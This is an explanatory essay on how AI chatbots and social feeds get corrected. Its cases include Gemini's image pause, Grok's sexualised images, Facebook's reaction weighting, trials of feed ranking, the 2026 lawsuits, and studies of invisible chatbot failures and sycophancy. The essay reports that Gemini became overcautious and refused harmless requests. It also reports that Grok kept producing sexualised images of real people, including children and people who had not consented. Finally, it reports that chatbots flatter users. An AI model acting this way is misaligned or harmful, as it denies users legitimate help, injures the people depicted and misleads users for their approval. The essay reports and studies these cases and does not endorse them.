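Google reversed a visible fault in 2024 by switching off part of a product. It added image generation to its chatbot Gemini at the beginning of February, and about three weeks later, pictures showing historical figures with the wrong ethnicity spread widely online. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on Thursday of that same week.

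Google had a diagnosis by the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce images of only one ethnic group. The tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back.

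That took about six months. In August 2024 Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return over the following days, at first only for paying users and only in English. The feature returned with a new image model, Imagen 3, and Google said it had also improved its evaluations and adversarial testing. Google still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people.

Google therefore took days to stop Gemini's bad images and half a year to offer good ones again. During that half-year, a teacher who wanted a picture of a nurse for a worksheet could not get one from Gemini, although nothing may have been wrong with how it drew nurses. Switching the feature off was only the first part of the correction, because Google intended Gemini to draw people.

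### Speed and precision

These cases involve five ways of correcting a chatbot, and the quick ones tend to be blunt or incomplete.

| Method | Example | How soon it took effect | What it cost or left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | ChatGPT, 27 April 2025 | The same night | The model's trained tendency to flatter |
| Filtering outputs | Grok, 8 July 2025 | The same day, according to Grok's account | Whatever the filter misses or wrongly blocks |
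| Rollback | ChatGPT, 28–29 April 2025 | About 24 hours | Milder flattery in the older version |
| Switching a feature off | Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Within the week of the outcry | No images of people for six months |
| Training or releasing a new model | GPT-5, August 2025 | More than three months after the rollback | A manner that some users found cold |

An edit to the system prompt takes effect with the next conversation, about as quickly as a new ranking weight in a feed. But the edit doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has to counteract what the model learned in training. OpenAI claimed only that its Sunday-night edit reduced much of the harm.

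A filter checks each reply after the model has written it and blocks those that break a rule. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account announced that xAI had taken steps to ban hate speech before Grok posted it. The difficulty is that filters make mistakes, and these add up when the fault is rare. Suppose one reply in a thousand is hateful, and a filter catches 95% of hateful replies but also blocks 1% of acceptable ones. Out of a million replies:

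1,000 hateful replies × 95% = 950 correctly blocked

999,000 acceptable replies × 1% = 9,990 wrongly blocked

The filter would block more than ten acceptable replies for every hateful one, and 50 hateful replies would still get through. Filters also work best on faults that are visible in a single reply, such as praise of Hitler. Software can't detect a statistical harm, such as a slight rise in how often a chatbot agrees with users, by checking one reply.

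A rollback is more dependable because staff already know how the old version behaves. But it also removes any good changes made since that version, which is why OpenAI went back no further than GG. A rollback also requires an earlier version without the fault, and Google had none for Gemini's image feature because the feature was only three weeks old.

Training a new model is the only one of the five options that can change the underlying tendency while keeping the rest of the product. It is also the slowest, and it can introduce new faults, which the developer would again have to foresee.

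All five depend on the developer controlling the copy that people use. Some companies release open weights, publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download and run. A company that later finds a fault can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded or force their owners to update them. The users who tried to recreate GPT-4o in 2026 could only make imitations. If its weights had been open, they could have kept using the original, including its tendency to flatter, for as long as they liked.

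### Grok's sexualised images

A company that can correct a fault may not do so promptly. In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

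The New York Times reporters used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children. Its definition included swimwear, so some of these pictures may have been jokes people made about themselves, as Musk's was.

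The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, a rate of about 0.5%, and from this estimated a total of more than 23,000. With 101 cases, chance alone could make the estimate about 20% too high or too low, giving a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500. Grok was posting these images publicly, so people could see that something was wrong from a single one, without any estimate of the total.

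Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reports that by 2 January the French government had accused Grok of producing "clearly illegal" content. X imposed its first restriction six days later, on 8 January according to the Times, by limiting image generation to paying users. Critics called this step "insulting" and "not effective", according to Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026). The restriction greatly reduced the number of images, but anyone willing to pay could still generate them.

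The chatbot generated an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, an average of 200,000 a day. At that rate, it would have generated about 1.2 million in the six days between the French complaint and the first restriction.

On 14 January X went further, announcing it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports a second measure that blocked users from generating such images on X only where they were illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general had opened investigations.

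The new rules had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. In February nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it still made sexualised images even after they told it the subjects had not consented. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

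Technical difficulty may explain some of this. A rule against revealing clothing is hard to define, as the leotards show, and users keep looking for wording that gets round it. But difficulty cannot explain why X did not turn the feature off while it worked on a better rule. Google had done so with Gemini's images of people, and xAI itself had disabled Grok's replies within 16 hours in July 2025. The company also restricted the images by country, keeping them available wherever the law allowed, which suggests it had fairly fine control over the feature.

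xAI had reasons to want the feature running. Musk had promoted it himself, and on 6 January Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced the highest engagement in X's history, although he did not mention the images. If xAI welcomed that attention, its slow response to the adult images may be weak evidence of whether it could steer Grok. The images of children are different because they appeared to break xAI's own policy, yet the company still took more than a week to restrict the tool that made them.

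Regulators have been even slower. Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on its Grok investigation in October. A European Union ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect in December, nearly a year after the flood of such images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had.

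The staged restrictions also made the fault harder to see. The Times could count millions of images in January because Grok had posted them publicly on X. Users of the app and website create images in private, so outsiders have to prompt the chatbot themselves to check for the fault, as the Reuters reporters did. They can confirm that Grok still produces such images, but only xAI can count them.

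## Why did the effects of recommender feeds take years to establish?

ChatGPT's most conspicuous flattery lasted five days, whereas Facebook's feed gave extra weight to angry reactions for about three years. The public learned the weights a year after the company had stopped, from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Because the documents record what Facebook's staff knew at each stage, they help show how much of the delay came from ignorance and how much from reluctance.

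### Facebook's weights from 2017 to 2020

In 2016 Facebook gave users five emoji as alternatives to the like button, labelled "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 the ranking counted each reaction as five likes. Facebook told the news site Mashable that it was weighting them only "a little more than likes". One employee warned internally that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible.

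A bigger change followed in January 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour what the company called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), mainly exchanges between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the point system that Facebook used to measure success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty. Multipliers then adjusted the total depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

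Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing was worse for people than talking to each other. Staff also discussed a commercial reason, the fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017. The teams that studied the decline never really worked out why it happened.

Facebook later lowered the weight of the angry reaction in three steps. The table shows how these changes would affect the scores of two invented posts. A viewer has a 10% chance of liking a friend's wedding photo and no chance of reacting to it angrily. The same viewer has a 4% chance of liking an attack on a politician and a 2% chance of reacting to it angrily. The scores count only likes and angry reactions, though the real formula had many more terms.

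| Period | Weight of "angry" | Attack on politician | Wedding photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.100 |

After the 2018 cut, this viewer would still have seen the attack first, and only the 2020 cuts put the photo above it.

Signs of trouble had appeared long before that. In the summer of 2018 Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly, and many said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a stake in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's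 traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its output, and attributed the increase to the ranking change. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. That year, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, abuse or low-quality news.

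Facebook responded in April 2019 by starting to demote posts that attracted a disproportionate amount of anger, though its effect is unclear from the documents. From July, staff proposed counting each angry reaction as one like or not at all. At the last minute, managers dropped a plan to apply such measures worldwide, and another attempt later that year also failed.

In September 2020 Facebook finally set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

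### Why an easy edit took so long

The employee who proposed changing the weight given to reactions described it as an easy fix compared with building software to recognise toxic comments. Two years still passed between the first user surveys and the final cut because Facebook had incomplete evidence and reasons not to act on the evidence it had.

The evidence from 2019 was a correlation. It showed that angry reactions were concentrated on bad posts, but not that lowering their weight would reduce the number of bad posts people saw. Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes, according to a 2020 document. At four likes each, they would have been worth about 1.7 billion likes, or less than 3% of the likes. The weight mattered because angry reactions were concentrated on a small set of posts, but someone looking at averages for the whole platform could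 reasonably have thought it unimportant.

Facebook was running other experiments on its feed throughout this period and could have settled the question sooner with an A/B test, so the company was partly responsible for the weak evidence. Outsiders could not run such a test because Facebook did not publish its weights.

Some employees also doubted that the company should discourage anger at all. One called it a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. A staff member later wrote that Facebook had taken the cautious option and chosen not to distinguish between emotions. There is no similar disagreement about whether a chatbot should invent court cases, because nobody wants it to.

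Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised how the Washington Post had framed the story in Merrill and Oremus's article. The 2017 decision is partly defensible, because engineers had to give a new button some weight and an emoji expresses a stronger feeling than a like. That might explain why Facebook started at five, but not why the weight stayed high after the findings of 2019.

Incentives explain more of the delay. Tests in August 2018 had shown that Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) change was slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of people who used Facebook each day. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented Zuckerberg with several possible fixes, including removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already removed it for civic and health information,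 where early tests had reduced false content. Stepanov wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

In August 2021, more than a year later, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. The reshare boost and the angry reaction were separate parts of the ranking, so removing one without losing engagement does not prove that the other could have been removed without loss. It does suggest that fear of losing engagement can delay a correction that turns out not to reduce it.

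Even a correction already in place could fail without anyone noticing. Facebook usually demoted a suspect post by halving its score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored in the hundreds, but a few reached a billion, which was enough to put a post at the top of the feed even after halving.

### A ranking fault that took five months to find

Incentives and disagreements about values mattered much less in a later case, a software bug that Facebook's staff agreed was a fault and treated as urgent. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes an internal report on it. Facebook's software was supposed to demote posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation. The bug was introduced in 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw misinformation surge through the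 feed. Views of posts from these accounts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. Meanwhile, the software had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers estimated that the failure had exposed as much as half of all feed views to potential risks of this kind.

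Users could hardly have detected the bug. Someone who normally saw ten posts a month from such accounts would have seen thirteen at the height of the surge, and each would have looked like posts Facebook had always allowed. The company noticed the surge because it tracked totals, but its engineers could not tell from a higher total which part of the ranking had failed. Restoring an earlier version would also have been awkward, since any version without the bug was more than two years old.

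Meta, Facebook's owner, confirmed the incident, but its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the bug "has not had any meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics." He said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal measures. He added that the bug did not affect the removal of posts that broke the rules outright, and that very few posts were eligible for demotion.

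Osborne offered no data to support this, as Carpenter (2022) complained in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. His statement was also about Meta's metrics, which could have returned to normal even if people had come to believe false stories. The public learned of the fault only because someone leaked the report at the end of March. Sahar Massachi, who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, accepted that bugs were inevitable in such a complex system but asked, "How would we even know?"

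### Turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

The Facebook documents show that ranking changed what people saw and what publishers and parties posted. Testing whether it also changed what people believed requires a randomised trial. Academics working with Meta ran the largest such trials during the 2020 American election.

According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the terms allowed Meta to reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote.

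*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular proposal that dropping the ranking from feeds would make people less polarised. The trial assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others with the usual ranking.

The change had large effects on what people did and saw. They spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* recounts that two companion experiments, which reduced reshared posts and posts from politically like-minded sources, also left attitudes unchanged.

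Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, and these overlapped with the trial. In the study, untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency changes were reducing such content, the usual ranking may compare less well with the chronological feed in ordinary times.

Facebook had announced the measures publicly, but Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal *Science* that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta replied that it had been forthcoming, according to Courthouse News. The dispute weakens any general claim about Facebook's ranking. However, the feed was still ranked even when it contained less misinformation than usual, and turning off the ranking had no measurable effect on attitudes.

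The trial would have had another limit even in a quieter year. Everyone in it already used a ranked feed, so it could show what happens when people stop using one, but not what had happened when they started.

### Turning the ranking on at X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching users in both directions between the ranked For You feed and the chronological feed of accounts they followed. X let users choose between the two feeds in 2023, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without X's help.

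The researchers recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month, through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76% were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds with equal probability. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey. About half had stayed on the feed they started with, and the rest had switched.

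Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on current issues than those who stayed, by 0.12 SD on an index combining all the questions on policy and political news. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

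Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. The index moved by 0.017 SD, well within what chance would produce, and in the same conservative direction as when the ranking was switched on. A shortage of participants can't explain this, because each group in this half of the trial had more than 1,800 people, enough by the sample-size formula to reliably detect a change of about 0.09 SD. The groups for switching the ranking on had only about 600 people each, so the estimate of 0.12 SD is less exact. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

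Part of the explanation is whom people chose to follow. The ranked feed showed people more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from those activists then also appear in the chronological feed, because it shows posts from the accounts a person follows.

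The researchers checked this with a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranking contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result supports the idea that a ranking can still affect what a user sees after they turn it off.

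This would also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram. If the ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what they thought, switching it off in 2020 would have been too late to show its effect. But the null result is equally consistent with Meta's ranking never having had a political effect, and no trial has tested this by switching a ranking on for people who were new to Facebook.

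The evidence for a lasting effect on X is also incomplete, because nobody in the trial moved to the ranked feed and then back again. The researchers instead compared people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study with people who had kept the default, and the two groups may respond differently. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have been to college. The result held after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

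A platform can correct its ranking completely while part of the effect on its users persists. Restoring an old ranking changes what the software does from then on, but it does not remove the accounts that people followed in the meantime. The platform could hardly remove those accounts without overriding choices that users regard as their own.

### Why outsiders need so long

Feeds are personalised, so researchers have no single feed to inspect. Facebook has said that its software can use more than 10,000 signals to predict how someone will respond to a post, so two people who follow the same accounts may see those accounts' posts in a different order. To learn what X's ranking did on average, Gauthier and colleagues had to collect feeds from hundreds of participants and classify the posts with software. They found that news organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds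 and 11.3% in the ranked ones.

The effect on each person is also small, so trials have to be large, which makes them expensive. YouGov approached 13,265 people, of whom 4,965 finished the trial. Only about 1,200 of those had started on the chronological feed, and the estimated effect of turning the ranking on depends entirely on them.

Control groups are scarce because a platform usually gives a new ranking to nearly everybody, which makes the ranking's effects hard to separate from those of other events. In Spain, a digital security company found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months. That period included Facebook's 2018 ranking change, but it also followed violent clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone similarly said that some partisan divisions in the United States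 had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

A/B tests provide a control group, but they can miss an important part of the harm. When the Polish party made its posts more negative, it did so for all its readers. If Facebook had kept a tenth of Polish users on the old ranking, they too would have seen angrier posts. Comparing them with everyone else would have shown how the new ranking reordered posts, but not how it changed what was posted. Detecting that change would require comparing whole countries or periods, which also differ in many other ways.

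The companies hold the data that would help most. Hagey and Horwitz's account of the MSI change appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* more than three and a half years after Zuckerberg announced it, and only because the newspaper had obtained internal documents. Without a leak, outsiders have to infer changes from what is public, which can take a lot of material. For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), researchers gathered 5.2 million posts from 40 news organisations, with nearly 7.9 billion user reactions, from 2016 to early 2025. Reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024.

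The researchers compared the news pages with 21 pages that did not carry news, where reactions rose over the same period. Since neither the supply of news nor interest in it had fallen, they concluded that Facebook had reduced the visibility of news in particular. The inference is fairly strong, but it covers only how many people saw and reacted to posts, not what those people came to think.

Researchers who want more than public data can work with a platform or study it without its help, and both approaches have drawbacks. Guess and colleagues worked with Meta and got access that no outsider could have had, but Meta made changes during the trial that could have affected their results. Gauthier and colleagues did not depend on X's cooperation, but they had a smaller sample and mostly had to rely on participants' own reports that they had used the assigned feed. X could still have changed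 its ranking during the seven weeks without the researchers knowing.

Publication then adds more delay. The X trial ended in September 2023. *Nature* received the paper in December 2024, accepted it in January 2026 and published it online in February. By then the result applied to a ranking from nearly two and a half years earlier, which X could have changed many times since.

### Harms that are still in dispute

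Political polarisation is the most studied of the suspected harms, and the results conflict. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking changed opinions on current issues but had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. In another experiment they cite, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X's feed, which did affect hostility between the parties. In a 2018 study, people who left Facebook became less polarised.

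These trials changed different things. Leaving Facebook removes the posts, the friends' comments and the time spent reading them, so researchers can't attribute its effect to the ranking alone. The browser experiment shows that reordering posts can alter hostility, but not that X's own ordering does so. The evidence for "filter bubbles", in which a ranking shows people only what they already agree with, is even weaker. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube have found little sign of them.

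Effects on mental health are harder to establish. In *8%*, Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023) summarise a large literature in which most studies find a small negative association between well-being and the use of digital technology or social media, with a correlation of about −0.12. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is only 1.4%. Hilbert and colleagues point out that childhood exposure to lead has a similar correlation with adult IQ, −0.11, and that governments have regulated lead for decades.

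The comparison shows that a small number can be important, but it does not establish that social media is the cause. Unhappy people may spend more time online, and the average may combine serious harm to a few with little or no harm to most. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of X's ranking on well-being in either direction. Their participants were about 50 years old on average and the study lasted only seven weeks, so the result tells us little about 13-year-olds on Instagram.

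Teenagers' own reports about Instagram do not resolve the matter, because they could not know how they would have felt without it. One of the documents Haugen disclosed had a headline stating that one in five teenagers felt worse about themselves because of Instagram. Meta replied that the headline could equally have stressed Instagram's positive or neutral effects. Hilbert and colleagues grant that Meta had a point, since 37% of teenagers in the same chart said Instagram made them feel better.

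Audits measure what a feed recommends, typically by setting up test accounts and counting the potentially harmful items. Across 151 such audits, Hilbert and colleagues found that about 8% to 10% of recommendations were potentially harmful, whether the platform was YouTube, TikTok, Amazon or another. They deliberately made no claim about how many people the recommendations harmed. Showing that a recommendation hurt anyone would face all the same problems as the trials.

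### How courts ruled on addictive design in 2026

American courts began to decide some of these questions before researchers had settled them. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. After deliberating for more than 40 hours, the jury decided that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, a young woman (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). It awarded her $6 million, half in compensation and half in punitive damages. Meta owed $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube $900,000 (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

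The jurors had to decide about one person, and they could consider her history, the testimony and the companies' conduct. An experiment like the one on X estimates an average effect across many people and cannot show which of them the feed affected. The verdict therefore does not measure how much feeds harm teenagers in general, and a small average effect does not show that the jury was wrong about this plaintiff. The claims also covered features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep new items coming without a click, so the verdict was not about ranking alone.

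In June the judge rejected Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed.

A second Los Angeles trial might have shown whether another jury would agree. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) describes the two plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, who said they started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine. TikTok and YouTube settled with both before the trial. Meta reached its last settlement on 30 October, after jury selection began, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, Snapchat's owner, settled on 2 November.

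A larger case, brought by American states, also ended in settlements. The federal trial opened in August, and Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta then agreed to pay 29 states $17.1 billion, and the judge approved the deal the day it became public, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Together with further agreements, the settlement covers nearly every state and could total $18 billion. Meta also promised to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. The sums suggest that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, but a settlement doesn't establish that the states were right.

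New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and in March 2026 a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services. The state then asked Judge Bryan Biedscheid to declare Meta a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with a right the whole community shares.

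Meta's lawyer, Alex Parkinson, argued that the state had shown only injuries to individual users. He said that if those injuries made social media a public nuisance, then drunk driving made alcohol one too, according to Claims Journal's *New Mexico Seeks $3.7B, Changes to Meta Platforms in Youth Harm Trial* (2026). Biedscheid disagreed, and on 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta officially ruled a public nuisance*. He ordered the company to pay a further $567 million to remedy the harm.

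Biedscheid repeatedly compared Meta to a polluting factory. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that a factory that contributes substantially to air pollution can be liable even if others pollute the air too. Under this standard, the court could reach a decision without determining how much of the crisis Meta caused, which researchers have found hard to estimate.

The missing measurement mattered more when the court turned to remedies. New Mexico had asked the court to make Meta redesign its algorithm to promote quality content for minors, but Biedscheid refused to order any change to the ranking. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* quotes him calling the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He also thought an order about how Meta displays content would probably violate the constitutional protection of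 free speech and Section 230, a law that shields platforms from much liability for what their users post.

He also did not restrict autoplay and infinite scroll. Meta's competitors use the same features, and he reasoned that restricting only Meta would put it at an unfair disadvantage. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*, he wrote that rules for the whole industry would need "legislative or executive branch action".

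## Which chatbot harms does no single transcript show?

Users never screenshot most bad chatbot replies, because they notice nothing wrong or don't bother to object. Potts and Sudhof call these conversations invisible failures. They looked for them in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote, without their names.

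Potts and Sudhof took a random sample of 100,000 English conversations, leaving out adversarial and explicit ones. Something went wrong in 62,557 of them (63%). The user openly reacted in 12% of these failures and gave no sign of a problem in 79%. In the remaining 9%, the user caught one problem but missed another.

AI models did most of the reading because some conversations involved complex code or several languages, and checking even one could take a person a lot of research. Three models marked each conversation for 63 possible signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or frustration from the user. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, then used only a summary of those signals to judge whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

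On a test sample of 10,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 made the same decisions as the other model 94% of the time when both worked from short summaries. Agreement fell to 86% when they worked from the full conversations. Part of that drop is unsurprising, since there is less to disagree about in a short summary. Two models can also agree with each other and still decide differently than a person would have.

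The 63% figure is based on a broad definition of failure. The most common label, "the walkaway", was for conversations that ended without complaint before the chatbot had fully met the user's need. Some of those users may have got all they wanted from an imperfect answer.

The 79% is probably too high for a different reason. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later chance to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, which is a fairer estimate of how often people let a fault pass when they could have mentioned it.

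A failure can go unnoticed even when a single transcript shows it. In what Potts and Sudhof call "the confidence trap", the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. An expert reading the conversation would recognise the error, but the only reader is the user, who needed the answer and may not be able to tell that it is wrong.

### Newer models and less skilled users

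The WildChat replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the questions from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The newer models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

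The fall is good evidence of progress, though it may be somewhat exaggerated. Opus 4.6 was now grading its own answers and those of similarly capable models, and it could have missed the kinds of errors it easily caught in older models. The finding that failures stayed invisible is much weaker. The original users never saw the new answers and so could not react to them, which meant nearly every failure in this test had to count as invisible.

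More recent conversations give some idea of which users let faults pass. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 27,000 from May 2023 to July 2025 and had a model rate how skilfully each person used the chatbot. They then set aside two large batches of near-identical conversations. Their percentages give these approximate numbers for every 100 conversations:

| Per 100 conversations | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
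|---|---|---|
| Something went wrong | 64 | 24 |
| The user openly reacted | 38 | 3 |
| The user gave no sign | 14 | 21 |

Skilled users ran into more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the rating model counted refining the chatbot's answers as a sign of skill and accepting them passively as a sign of its absence. Even so, public complaints probably come mostly from skilled users, and developers may hear little about faults that mainly affect beginners.

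### Flattery that could pass for good advice

Sycophancy is harder to recognise than a factual error because readers can seldom look up the answer to a question about someone's personal life. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

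An earlier version under the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes the tests in detail. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models said on average that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

Any one of those replies might be defensible, since a Reddit vote can be mistaken and the writer may have left out something important. The tendency to side with the user appears only across many quarrels. Outsiders could measure it without the companies' help, because anyone can send the same 2,000 posts to a chatbot and count how often it sides with the user.

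Researchers needed experiments to find out what the flattery does to people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person either a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do or a version that did not. Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points further towards being in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

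The effects were larger in a second experiment, where 804 people read a description of an invented conflict and a single chatbot reply. Flattery raised the rating of being in the right by 2.04 points and lowered willingness to make amends by 1.45. People's views of a stranger's quarrel are easier to change than their views of their own, so the first experiment is the better guide to ordinary use. Both experiments measured people's stated intentions straight after reading or talking, not whether they later apologised.

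Participants in both experiments rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. An A/B test that measures satisfaction and return visits would therefore tend to favour flattery, as OpenAI's did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A flattered person also cannot tell from their own conversation that another chatbot would have left them more willing to apologise.

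### Distress and distorted beliefs

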